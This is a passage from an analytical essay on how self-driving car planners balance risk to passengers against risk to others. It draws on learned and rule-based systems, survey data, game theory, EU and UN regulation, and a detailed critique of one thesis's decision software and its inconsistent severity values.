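The training program multiplies the risk cost by a penalty, which it raises while the cost is above the limit L and lowers when the cost is below it. In selfish mode, the cost is 10 times the average of the risks that the others pose to the ego vehicle. In ethical mode, it is 3.33 times the sum of Geisslinger and colleagues' terms for overall risk, equality and the worst-off.

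Li and Okhrin trained the agents on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested them on 75 others. The table gives the average risks for their full method at each limit.

| | L = 0.6 | L = 0.75 | L = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle, selfish mode | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| Ego vehicle, ethical mode | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Others, selfish mode | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Others, ethical mode | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

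An agent that learned only from the rewards, with no risk cost, had average risks of 0.082 to itself and 0.398 to others. Compared with this agent, the selfish mode reduced the risk to others by 61% to 75%, although its cost function does not include that risk. The researchers attribute this to the smoother and safer trajectories that a car takes to protect itself.

They also conclude that the ethical mode is safer for the ego vehicle than the selfish one, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. If it is safer, an egoist should choose the ethical mode, and the two theories would largely stop conflicting. At the loosest limit, however, the selfish mode had the lower risk to the ego vehicle, 0.025 against 0.031. A looser limit should allow more risk, so it is odd that the selfish mode did best there. Results may vary between training runs by as much as they differ between modes.

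The same limit is also not equally strict in the two modes. Suppose the ego vehicle's risk is 0.03 and the only other road user's risk is 0.09. The average of the two risks and the difference between them are both 0.06, so the ethical cost is at least 3.33 × 0.12 = 0.40. The selfish cost is at most 10 × 0.03 = 0.30. An agent in ethical mode must drive more carefully to stay under the same limit, and careful driving protects everyone, including its own passengers. A fair test would first set the limits so that both agents drove equally cautiously, for example at the same average speed.

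The selfish mode is not purely selfish either, because both modes share a reward function that deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The selfish agent therefore had a direct incentive to spare other people, and a larger one to spare pedestrians and cyclists, who could do its passengers the least harm. Training a true egoist would require removing these penalties.

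With a written rule, an engineer can look up the numbers behind any manoeuvre. This isn't possible with a learned rule, because the agent uses the formula only during training. On the road, a neural network turns the positions and speeds around the car directly into a target speed and position, and any weight the formula gave to the passenger is spread over all the network's parameters. The limit on risk applies to an average over many journeys, so an agent can satisfy it and still put one cyclist at very high risk.

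An agent can also fail to learn the rule in training. Risk is close to zero for almost all of ordinary driving, with rare peaks, so the agent gets few chances to learn from danger. The full method therefore replays the risky moments more often during training and gives the agent a memory of recent traffic. Li and Okhrin also tested versions without the replay or without the memory. In the training runs for ethical mode with a limit of 1.0, only the full method kept to the limit. In five of the six comparisons, the agents without the replay or without the memory put others at greater risk in ethical mode than in selfish mode, although a buyer who read only the cost functions would have expected the opposite.

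An engineer can change the balance in a written rule by editing w, and can calculate beforehand that the car in the two-path scene will switch at 2. To change it in a learned rule, she has to retrain the agent and then measure what it learned. She could run the same scene many times, raising the passenger's risk a little each time, and record where the agent changes its choice. The ratio of the risks at that point is the passenger weight the agent applies in that scene. She would have to repeat the measurement in other scenes, because the training doesn't force the weight to be the same in every scene.

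## Deciding who sets the balance between passengers and others

Somebody has to choose the passenger weight, the number by which a planner multiplies risk to passengers before adding it to risk to others. The person in the car, the manufacturer, a fleet operator or lawmakers could choose it. Public opinion is not a clear guide, because many people want one weight for their own car and another for everybody else's.

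### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, with 1,928 participants in total. Most questions concerned a car that could save pedestrians by killing its own passenger.

| Participants | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
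| 451 | Saving between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | Riding with somebody else, such as a family member | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 267 | Dividing 100 points among algorithms | Median for a car that kills its passenger to save ten: 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying |
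| 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 393 | Buying a car with and without such regulation | Median likelihood of 21 with it, 59 without |

The researchers call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in cars that minimise deaths but are tempted to protect themselves. They compare these people to parents who oppose compulsory vaccination because they see a risk to their own child, even though refusing increases the risk to other children.

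The surveys measured stated intentions in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and the researchers warn that opinion may change. The surveys also presented every outcome as certain, so a participant who imagined riding with her child had to picture the car killing them both. A real buyer would choose between two small risks. Krügel and Uhl did ask about risks and found some willingness to share them, but they asked how cars should manoeuvre, not which car people would buy.

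Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law requiring impartial cars could lead to more deaths by putting off buyers. The outcome depends mostly on how much safer self-driving cars are than human drivers. Suppose that human-driven cars would cause 100 deaths a year in some region, and that impartial self-driving cars would cause 20 if everybody used them. Suppose also that cars favouring their passengers would cause 4% more deaths than impartial ones, or 20.8, which matches the difference in total harm in Geisslinger's simulations. If half of all drivers switch to cars that favour passengers, 60.4 people die each year. An impartial law prevents more deaths only if more than 49.5% of drivers still switch, so its benefit disappears if it puts off one in a hundred of those buyers.

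But if impartial cars would cause 95 deaths and passenger-favouring ones would cause 98.8, the law would lead to fewer deaths as long as more than 12% of drivers switched. So the objection is strong only for cars that are much safer than human drivers. The economics paper *Autonomous Vehicles* models the same trade-off. In its model, the best level of passenger protection depends on how much safer the cars are, how much drivers care about others and how reluctant they are to adopt the cars.

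### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider letting the passenger decide, using a control with three settings. The altruist setting puts other people's lives first, the egoist setting puts the passengers' lives first, and the impartial setting counts everyone equally. If the car must kill either its one passenger or several pedestrians, it saves the passenger only on the egoist setting. If the passenger is safe and the car must kill either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it minimises deaths on every setting.

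Their main reason for the knob is legal. Many legal systems excuse a driver who kills somebody to save her own life, under the defence of necessity. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger, so he may not have that defence, particularly if his program kills many people to save one. With a knob, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice. Contissa and colleagues think necessity could then protect her from criminal punishment, although she might still have to pay compensation.

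This argument is weak in one respect, because Contissa and colleagues themselves say the necessity defence requires a present danger, and a passenger who selects egoism on Monday is not yet in danger from a crash on Friday. They accept that choosing in advance removes another of the human driver's defences, the distinction between killing and letting die. A court might conclude that it weakens the necessity defence too.

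Because real cars have to act on probabilities, the researchers also describe a continuous knob. Its position x, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the importance of anyone else's. The passenger weight is therefore x / (1 − x).

| Knob position | Passenger weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

In one of their examples, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. With the knob at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves because that score is lower. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 70%, staying on course would score only 0.28 and the car would hit him, although an impartial car would swerve.

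With the knob at 0.95, near the end of the scale, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% chance of death. At 0.99, it does so to spare her a 2% chance. Turning the knob from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the passenger's weight relative to the pedestrian's by more than five, and a user might not realise that such a small movement has so large an effect.

Contissa and colleagues doubt that such choices would be lawful and want each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. In *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014), Patrick Lin opposes adjustable settings and argues that a manufacturer is also liable if its knob allows an illegal choice. Contissa and colleagues agree with him about liability.

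They do not propose a number for the limit. One way to find it would be to ask how large a risk to yourself would excuse causing somebody else's certain death. If the answer is a 50% chance of dying, the highest permissible weight is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the knob should stop at about 0.67. If the answer is 10%, the highest weight is 10. People without engineering training can then debate the limit.

Even with a knob, someone else has to define "impartial". Suppose that staying on course has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A rule that minimises expected deaths keeps the car on course (0.9 expected deaths against 1.8). A rule that minimises the highest risk to any one person makes the car swerve. Contissa and colleagues prefer the first rule. They argue that someone who did not know which of the four people she would be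 should choose a 22.5% chance of death (0.9 / 4) over a 45% chance (1.8 / 4).

Buyers could make a similar choice without a knob if manufacturers sold cars with different fixed settings. In a dissertation, Yoo (2023) proposes decision software that supports two types of car, to reconcile moral values with self-interest. Bonnefon and colleagues expect few people would ride in the impartial type if both were on sale.

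### The case for one compulsory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want one compulsory setting for everybody. They argue that even people who care only about their own safety should want to give up the choice of setting.

An example in which you and another driver share the same roads can show why. The table gives invented figures for each driver's yearly risk of death, in millionths, with yours first.

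| | The other car is impartial | The other car is egoist |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car is impartial** | 8 and 8 | 13 and 6 |
| **Your car is egoist** | 6 and 13 | 11 and 11 |

Choosing egoism reduces your risk from 8 to 6 if the other car is impartial, and from 13 to 11 if the other car is egoist. The same is true for the other driver, so you both choose egoism and each end up with a risk of 11 instead of 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that requires the impartial setting gives each of you a risk of 8. A promise would not work as well, because each of you would gain by breaking it. An agreement between manufacturers has a similar weakness, because a company that broke it could attract buyers who want their own car to protect them.

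The same thing happens with many drivers. On these numbers, a driver's risk is 8, plus 5 times the share of other cars that are egoist, minus 2 if her own car is egoist. A lone egoist has a risk of 6. She remains better off than under the compulsory rule until 40% of other drivers have also chosen the egoist setting. At that point, drivers who kept the impartial setting have a risk of 10.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on Gogoll and Müller's paper, gives an example with three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1 under the compulsory setting and 1.5 if everyone chooses selfishly. These figures follow if one car holds two people, the other holds one, and everybody in one of the cars must die. The compulsory setting is impartial, so it always sacrifices the car with one person. With selfish settings, the car that happens to control the outcome saves its own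 occupants, so one or two people die with equal probability. Each person's chance of dying falls from 1/2 under selfish settings to 1/3 under the compulsory one.

That calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in either car. A commuter who always drives alone would certainly die in this situation under the compulsory rule, but would have an even chance of surviving with selfish settings. Someone who always travels with a companion would have the same even chance with selfish settings, but would certainly survive under the compulsory rule. People who usually drive alone therefore have a selfish reason to oppose a rule based on the number of people in each car. Counting each car as one would treat them the same as everyone else, but if the choice between cars were then random, the expected number of deaths would return to 1.5.

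The game also assumes that drivers pay nothing for the danger they create. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoist settings, which could change the result. At $13 million per statistical life, choosing egoism in the table is worth $26 a year to the driver and costs the other driver $65. An extra premium of $65 would make egoism a bad deal for most people without forcing them to give it up. Rich drivers could still pay it and put others at risk, which many people would find as objectionable as selling the right to run red lights.

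### People who have no setting

Pedestrians and cyclists can't retaliate by choosing egoism themselves, so the game doesn't include them, even though they may suffer most of the harm.

In Geisslinger's simulations, the egoist planner caused less harm than the utilitarian one to people in vehicles, including other vehicles, but more than twice as much to pedestrians and cyclists. If real traffic worked like this, drivers would not face a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be slightly safer with egoist cars. Pedestrians and cyclists would be in more danger. The evidence is thin, since only one car in each scene changed its planner, but it is a reason not to assume that drivers' common interest favours an impartial rule.

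Suppose a driver's risk is 8 if all cars are impartial and 7 if all are egoist, while a pedestrian's risk is 20 with impartial cars and 30 with egoist ones. A driver who never walks is safer with egoist cars. Someone who spends a share q of her travelling time on foot has a risk of 8(1 − q) + 20q with impartial cars and 7(1 − q) + 30q with egoist ones. Impartial cars are safer for her if q is more than 1/11, about 9%. Gogoll and Müller's appeal to self-interest would therefore still apply to many people, but not everyone.

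For drivers who hardly ever walk, the rule needs a moral justification. A utilitarian can point out that it reduces each pedestrian's risk by 10 units and adds only 1 to each driver's. Others might say that a child walking to school should not have to bear extra danger for a driver's benefit, whatever the total risk.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and compulsory settings and defends having no ethics setting. An engineer can leave out a special module for unavoidable crashes, but a planner that adds up risks always has a passenger weight. Leaving the weight out of the formula sets it to 1, and leaving out other people's risk produces the pure egoist rule.

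*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) defends a hybrid of personal and compulsory settings, drawing on research into how people's choices depend on the way options are presented. One possible version is a knob with a legal range and an impartial factory setting. Passengers could take on more risk for the sake of others, but could shift only a limited amount of risk onto people who had no say.

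### When nobody buys the car

When a rider pays for a robotaxi trip, the operator's software already contains the weight given to passengers relative to others. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites the International Energy Agency's figure of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States, where fleets more than doubled in 2025. The agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035.

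A fleet operator that owns both cars in the table has no reason to protect one at the other's expense. The total risk is 16 if both are impartial, 19 if one is egoist and 22 if both are, so the operator chooses the impartial setting. If it owns only some of the cars on the road, making one of them egoist lowers that car's risk by 2 but raises the risk to its other cars by 5 times the operator's share of traffic. Egoism therefore benefits the operator only if its share is below 40%, so the operator of a small fleet has the same incentive as a private driver.

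This reasoning covers only people in cars. How an operator treats pedestrians depends on what their injuries cost it. An operator that cared only about money would use

passenger weight = cost to the operator of a passenger's injury / cost of the same injury to somebody outside.

Suppose that riders accept terms that limit their compensation to $1 million, while a pedestrian can claim $2 million. The weight on passengers is then 0.5, and the taxi favors pedestrians over its own customers. If news of an injured passenger also costs the company $3 million in lost bookings, the weight rises to 2. If the city suspends the company's permit after a taxi injures a pedestrian, the weight falls again. None of these amounts reflects what riders or pedestrians would accept, so leaving the decision to the operator is hard to defend under either moral theory.

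Discouraging customers is less of a worry for taxis than for cars people buy. If impartiality adds 2 millionths to the yearly risk of someone who takes 500 trips a year, the extra risk per trip is 4 in a billion. At $13 million per statistical life, avoiding that risk is worth about five cents. A slightly lower fare or a shorter wait would matter more to most riders, unless a rival company frightened them with advertisements about cars that sacrifice their passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues asked about buying a car, so we can't tell from their figures how many riders such a campaign would win over.

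A fleet is also easier to regulate than millions of owners who each choose their own setting. The operator can change the weight in all its cars with one software update, and an inspector has only one setting to check.

### What regulators require

The European Union has an explicit rule about passengers, but it sets no numerical weight for them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. When a collision threatens, a car may not give protecting people outside it lower priority than protecting people inside. If every option endangers life, the car may not weight people by personal characteristics, which is also the German position. The manufacturer should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

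A passenger weight above 1 seems incompatible with the first of these requirements. A weight of 1 or lower seems to comply, since the clause doesn't prohibit giving passengers less weight than other people. An ethical knob sold in the EU would therefore have to limit the passenger weight to a maximum of 1, the impartial setting.

A car designed to protect the greater number of people may endanger one pedestrian to protect four passengers. The regulation does not specify whether this counts as putting the pedestrian's protection second. It probably doesn't, since the car would make the same choice if the four people were outside. It is also unclear whether the clause applies to ordinary driving, such as how much room a car leaves a cyclist, because it appears among the requirements for emergencies and does not expressly mention ordinary driving.

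For ordinary driving, the regulation applies the broader test of whether the car is free of unreasonable risk. It defines this by comparing the overall risk to occupants and other road users with the risk from a manually driven vehicle. Suppose human-driven taxis in a town injure 15 occupants and 15 other people a year, and automated taxis would injure 4 occupants and 16 others. Total injuries would fall from 30 to 20, so the automated fleet could pass the test even though it would injure more people outside the taxis.

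The regulation applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to automated parking. Under the EU's small-series approval scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting that limit, starting with automated parking, but did not change the clause about passengers.

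A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a central principle of the January draft is that the system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties, including audited safety management, credible testing, on-road monitoring and data recording, but does not mention the balance between passengers and others.

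The UN rules also leave much of the proof of safety to the manufacturer. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely less on fixed tests than on safety management, monitoring and the safety case (the manufacturer's documented argument that the car is safe). A manufacturer could state in its safety case how much weight the car gives to passengers, and an authority could ask for this information.

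The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. Countries have six months to object to the draft regulation under that agreement (United Nations, 2026), and an official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027 (The Korea Herald). The United Kingdom also supported the rules. The United States and China voted for them under the 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition.

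The US representative had said in January that her government would publish the draft for public comment. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that China has also written its own compulsory standard, which was awaiting approval in June. The standard sets minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation, requires better information for users and adds standard test scenarios. The report does not mention any weighting of passengers against others.

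### What manufacturers say

Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, corrected the statement that Mercedes-Benz would put its passengers first. According to Autohub's *Unfälle mit autonomen Autos*, Daimler said that the press had misrepresented the remark and that it had not decided to favour occupants. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems should weigh human lives against each other, and that the law in Germany and elsewhere forbids this. It added that its engineers were concentrating on avoiding such dilemmas, and that it would do what the law and public acceptance allowed.

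Avoiding dilemmas is a sensible aim, but every way of avoiding them distributes some risk, and the correction leaves open who bears it. A company can decline to choose victims in a crash and still sell a car that keeps a metre further from trucks than from bicycles. Google's 2014 patent on positioning a car within its lane describes this kind of choice, although it does not show how any car on the road behaves.

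An engineer at a company that defers to the law and the public still has to choose a weight, because neither supplies a number. EU law appears to cap the weight at 1 in emergencies, and the Bonnefon surveys suggest that people approve of cars that minimize total deaths but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. Regulators could find out which weight the engineer chose by requiring manufacturers to run a standard set of scenes and report the point in each at which the car switches from protecting its passengers to protecting someone else.

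## A system built and tested from eight ranked concerns

Three engineers at the University of Sheffield ranked the things a car should protect under several moral theories, and one of them then wrote software that steers a simulated car by those rankings. In *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) propose a car whose user selects a theory on the dashboard screen. The car stores the choice and uses it only when it cannot avoid a collision. Millan Blanquel's thesis, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (2021), describes the program and its tests. It includes the decision procedures and the program's logs, so readers can check whether each manoeuvre follows from the selected theory.

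### The eight concerns

The idea of a ranked list comes from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, who applied it to an unmanned aircraft. The Sheffield engineers chose eight concerns to cover everyone and everything likely to be in a road accident:

| Rank | Utilitarian setting | Egoist setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm the fewest people | Do not harm passengers |
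| 2 | Do the least damage to people | Do not harm people outside the car |
| 3 | Do not harm passengers; do not harm people outside the car (equal) | Harm the fewest people |
| 4 | | Do the least damage to people |
| 5 | Do not harm vehicles with people in them | The same |
| 6 | Do not harm children or incapacitated people in the car | The same |
| 7 | Do not harm animals | The same |
| 8 | Do not hit objects | The same |

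The utilitarian column ranks the number of people harmed first, which departs from utilitarianism. If the ranking is a strict priority, that number always comes before how badly people are hurt, and the car would kill one person rather than bruise two. Millan Blanquel and colleagues explain the concern about damage by saying it is better to injure two people who survive than to sacrifice one. But they put that concern first only under distributive justice, a setting based on Rawls. Under utilitarianism it comes second and, if the priority is strict, can only break ties.

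"People outside the car" means pedestrians and bystanders. The occupants of other vehicles come fifth under both theories, although a utilitarian has no reason to rank a van driver below a pedestrian. The sixth concern is redundant because children in the car are passengers, whom an earlier concern already covers. The thesis kept it from the 2020 paper, where it mattered because of an additional "deontological" ranking that the thesis dropped. That ranking gave children and incapacitated passengers the same top priority as people outside the car, on the grounds that they had not knowingly accepted the risk of travelling.

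### From a collision warning to a steering command

The program works as follows:

1. When it detects a coming collision, it brakes. If there is too little time for that, it chooses between steering left, steering right and keeping its direction.
2. It identifies what is on each side. For a vehicle, it also works out the type of collision: angle, head-on, rear-end or sideswipe.
3. It looks up a crash-severity value, α, for that type of collision or object.
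4. It looks up a score, β, for what it cannot avoid on that side. The score is 0.4 for pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects.
5. It adds the two to get a severity score, γ = α + β. Lower is better.
6. The procedure for the selected theory picks a direction, and the program sends the command to the simulated car.

For example, the published severity value for a rear-end collision is 0.072, so running into the back of a vehicle scores 0.372. Hitting a pedestrian scores 0.17 + 0.4 = 0.57. Speed doesn't affect the score, so a crash at walking pace counts the same as one at 50 km/h.

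In the published values, fixed objects score 0.14 to 0.20, an animal 0.25, vehicles in traffic 0.31 to 0.47, and a pedestrian 0.57. These scores are far enough apart that adding the severity values can never change the order of the types, so severity only decides between two things of the same type.

Passengers have no score of their own, which leads to bad choices. A tree scores 0.171 and a dog 0.25, so a car that compares these scores hits the tree, even though that is far more dangerous for its passengers. In NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2018*, a collection of US crash statistics, about 0.6% of the passenger cars whose most harmful event was hitting a fixed object were in fatal crashes. For collisions with animals, the 2022 figures in Michigan Auto Law's *National Safety Council Stats for Head On Collisions* (2025) come to roughly 0.015%. Both rankings put passengers well above animals,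 but a car that follows the scores puts them at greater risk to spare the dog.

### The two procedures and the legal limit

Both procedures take a free lane if there is one. If not, the utilitarian procedure compares the number of passengers with the number of people outside the car:

- **More people outside:** steer to the side with the lower severity score.
- **More passengers:** if the car can miss the pedestrians on one side only, steer to that side. If it can't miss them on either side, compare how many pedestrians are on each side, and keep direction if there are more on the left.

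The egoist procedure makes the same comparison:

- **At least as many passengers as people outside:** take the direction with the lowest severity score.
- **More people outside:** rule out hitting them, then take the direction with the lowest severity score.

The last rule is the legal limit. Millan Blanquel and colleagues argue that a car may not sacrifice two or more people to save one, so egoism can apply only when the people outside do not outnumber the passengers. The program goes further than their argument because it also switches egoism off when three pedestrians face two passengers.

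The limit is weak because it compares numbers of people and ignores how badly each would be hurt, so it would let a car kill one pedestrian to spare one passenger a bruise. The EU rule against giving people outside the car lower priority in an emergency would probably make that choice unlawful, whatever the numbers.

The egoist procedure also has no way to favour passengers. An egoist rule needs a separate figure for the danger to the people in the car, but the severity score combines the danger to everyone and is highest for hitting a pedestrian. A car that followed the printed procedure exactly would therefore often behave altruistically.

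### Four scenes, one result

Millan Blanquel tested five theories in four simulated scenes. In each scene, the car is driving at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) on a four-lane road when a person steps out in front of it.

| Scene | Passengers | Pedestrians | Left | Right | Utilitarian and egoist settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 1 | free lane | parked car | turn left, hit nobody |
| II | 2 | 2 | oncoming lorry | second pedestrian, parked car | keep direction, hit one pedestrian |
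| IIIA | 1 | 2 | oncoming lorry | parked car | turn right, hit the parked car |
| IIIB | 2 | 1 | oncoming lorry | parked car | keep direction, hit the pedestrian |

(For scene II, the thesis lists one passenger among the starting conditions, but its description and one of the logs have two.)

The utilitarian and egoist settings led to the same manoeuvre every time. The other three settings, distributive justice, Kantian ethics and altruism, differed in scenes II and IIIB, where they led the car to hit a vehicle instead of a pedestrian. Millan Blanquel attributes the identical outcomes to the small number of available manoeuvres and argues that the logged reasoning matters more than the final choice.

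The number of manoeuvres only partly explains why the two settings agreed. In scene I, any theory would choose the free lane. In IIIA, the legal limit switched egoism off. In II and IIIB, the program treated the passengers as the larger group, so both settings protected them. Two procedures that depend on the same head count will rarely disagree. None of the scenes sets one passenger against one pedestrian, which would have been the clearest test.

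### Two passengers and one pedestrian

The theories could have led to different choices in Scene IIIB if the program had estimated harm. The table below gives the expected serious injuries, calculated from the invented injury curves in the earlier pedestrian example. It assumes that the car hits at its full speed of 14 m/s, the pedestrian weighs 75 kg, the parked car is empty and as heavy as the moving one, and the 10-tonne lorry has only a driver in it.

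| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Two passengers | Lorry driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep direction | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Right, into the parked car | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Left, into the lorry | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

A utilitarian car would hit the parked car, because that causes about a tenth of the harm of keeping going, while a purely egoist car would keep going, because that is safest for its passengers. The "utilitarian" car in the test kept going, so on these figures it behaved like an egoist car.

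It did so because two passengers outnumber one pedestrian. The log records the priority as protecting the passengers and lists severity scores of 0.312 for turning right and 0.372 for turning left, but none for keeping direction. That score would have been 0.57 on the thesis's own values, the worst of the three. Millan Blanquel also says the system assumes that hitting a pedestrian is fatal. On that assumption, the car would kill the pedestrian to spare its two passengers a collision with a parked car, which has a severity value of only 0.012.

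A larger group of passengers can outweigh one pedestrian in a utilitarian sum, but only if the passengers are in enough danger. With the figures above, the car would need more than 25 passengers before hitting the pedestrian became the less harmful choice.

Even "harm the fewest people" does not clearly support what the car did. If the passengers are unhurt when the car hits the pedestrian, keeping direction harms one person, while hitting the parked car may harm two. But in the same scene, the distributive-justice setting counted three people affected by keeping direction and two by turning right. The same program therefore counts people in two ways that favour different manoeuvres.

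The printed utilitarian procedure covers cases in which the car can miss the pedestrians on one side or on neither, but not this scene, where the car could miss the pedestrian on either side. The car may have kept its direction because it had no instruction to turn. In scene II, the printed procedure would have sent a car with more passengers than pedestrians to the left, the only side without a pedestrian, but the simulated car kept going. The program used in the tests evidently differs from the one in the thesis.

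Adding the missing score would correct the utilitarian car, but the egoist procedure uses the same score, so it would turn right as well. To distinguish the two theories, the program has to record the danger to passengers and the danger to others separately.

### Where the severity values come from

Millan Blanquel took the severity values from US fatal-crash statistics and describes them as a measure of how dangerous each type of crash is. They appear to be each type's share of all fatal crashes. This comparison uses the 2022 figures reproduced by Michigan Auto Law:

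| Type of crash | Thesis value | Share of fatal crashes | Fatal crashes per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| Rear-end | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.8 |
| Sideswipe | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.7 |
| Head-on | 0.010 | 0.10 | 10.8 |
| Pedestrian | 0.17 | 0.14 | 40.7 |

(The sideswipe figures for 2022 include some other two-vehicle collisions.)

Most of the thesis values are close to the shares, even though the years differ. The exception is the head-on value, which looks like 0.10 with a misplaced decimal point.

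A crash type's share of fatal crashes depends on how common it is as well as how deadly it is. According to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*, angle collisions cause more deaths than any other kind of collision between motor vehicles, about 8,400 in 2024, but they are also very common. A car that is about to crash needs an estimate of how dangerous that crash would be. Per crash, a head-on collision is more than four times as deadly as an angle collision and about 14 times as deadly as a rear-end one. The thesis table makes the rear-end collision seven times worse than the head-on one, so their ratio is wrong by a factor of about 100. Correcting the decimal point would remove only a factor of 10.

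The contrast is similar for lorries, which the test car could meet head-on in three of the four scenes. Based on US government figures in FMCSA's *Large Trucks in Crashes by Manner of Collision and Crash Severity, 2020*, about 15% of front-to-front crashes involving large trucks were fatal, compared with 1% of front-to-rear ones.

The logs do not match the published table either. When the program identifies a head-on collision, it usually adds 0.072, which is the table's value for a rear-end collision. When it identifies a rear-end collision, it adds 0.027, the value for a sideswipe. Some logs also contain object scores of 0.25 and 0.35, which are not among the four published scores.

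In scene IIIA, these discrepancies changed the result. The utilitarian log identifies a rear-end collision on the right and a head-on collision on the left, with an object score of 0.25 for each:

| | Right, into the parked car | Left, into the lorry | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the log | 0.25 + 0.027 = 0.277 | 0.25 + 0.072 = 0.322 | turns right |
| Values in the published table | 0.25 + 0.072 = 0.322 | 0.25 + 0.010 = 0.260 | turns left |

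The car made the sensible choice only because the program did not use the published values, which would have made it drive into an oncoming lorry.

Deaths per crash would be a better measure than shares of fatal crashes, but they average over all speeds and do not show who died. Millan Blanquel acknowledges that the statistics do not separate pedestrians from passengers, and that the outcome for a pedestrian depends on speed. An injury model that estimates harm to each person from the change in speed avoids both problems.

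### Scenes that separate the theories

Millan Blanquel concludes that the program captures each theory because its choices agree with the ranked concerns. That standard is too easy to meet. If the concerns misstate the theory, a program can follow them perfectly and still misrepresent it. A faulty program can also pass by luck in a scene where every theory leads to the same choice.

A better test begins with scenes in which correct versions of the two rules must disagree. If P is the total risk to passengers and O the total risk to everyone else, manoeuvres A and B separate the rules when

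P(A) < P(B) and O(A) − O(B) > P(B) − P(A).

The egoist car then takes A, and the utilitarian car takes B. In scene IIIB, where A is keeping direction and B is hitting the parked car, O differs by 0.50 and P by 0.04. A gap that wide is useful because moderate errors in the harm estimates won't change the expected answer. An engineer can search recorded or simulated traffic for scenes that meet the condition and keep those with the widest gaps.

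The right answer should not always be to keep direction, since a program that fails to decide may do that anyway. Suppose a concrete barrier blocks the road, and the car can avoid it only by hitting a pedestrian on the shoulder. On the invented curves, hitting the barrier at 14 m/s gives each passenger a harm of 0.12.

| Passengers | Total harm, barrier | Total harm, pedestrian | Utilitarian car | Egoist car |
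|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.51 | hits the barrier | hits the pedestrian |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.51 | hits the barrier | hits the pedestrian |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | hits the barrier | hits the pedestrian |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | hits the pedestrian | hits the pedestrian |

This series also shows whether a program only compares head counts. Such a program changes its choice when the second passenger gets in, whereas a correct utilitarian car changes its choice at the fifth. The test checks only whether the code follows the theory it is meant to implement, not whether any car should be allowed to hit the pedestrian.

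Engineers should test the legal limit separately. Adding pedestrians should never change what a purely egoist car does when the limit is off, but when it is on, the choice should change exactly when the people outside outnumber the passengers. The limit was on in scene IIIA, so the result is not evidence of how the egoist rule works without it.

The next step is to vary the weights. Millan Blanquel tried multiplying the severity value and the object score instead of adding them, and the utilitarian car made the same choices in every scene. This is only limited evidence that the choice of formula doesn't matter. When passengers are the larger group, as the program judged them to be in scenes II and IIIB, the printed procedure never uses the score, so no formula for it could have changed the choice. A simple check is to enter an absurd value, such as 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian. If the car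 still hits the pedestrian, the value has no influence on the decision. For values that do, the engineer can vary each one over its plausible range and record where the choice changes. This would have quickly exposed the wrong head-on value, which sends the car into the lorry in scene IIIA.

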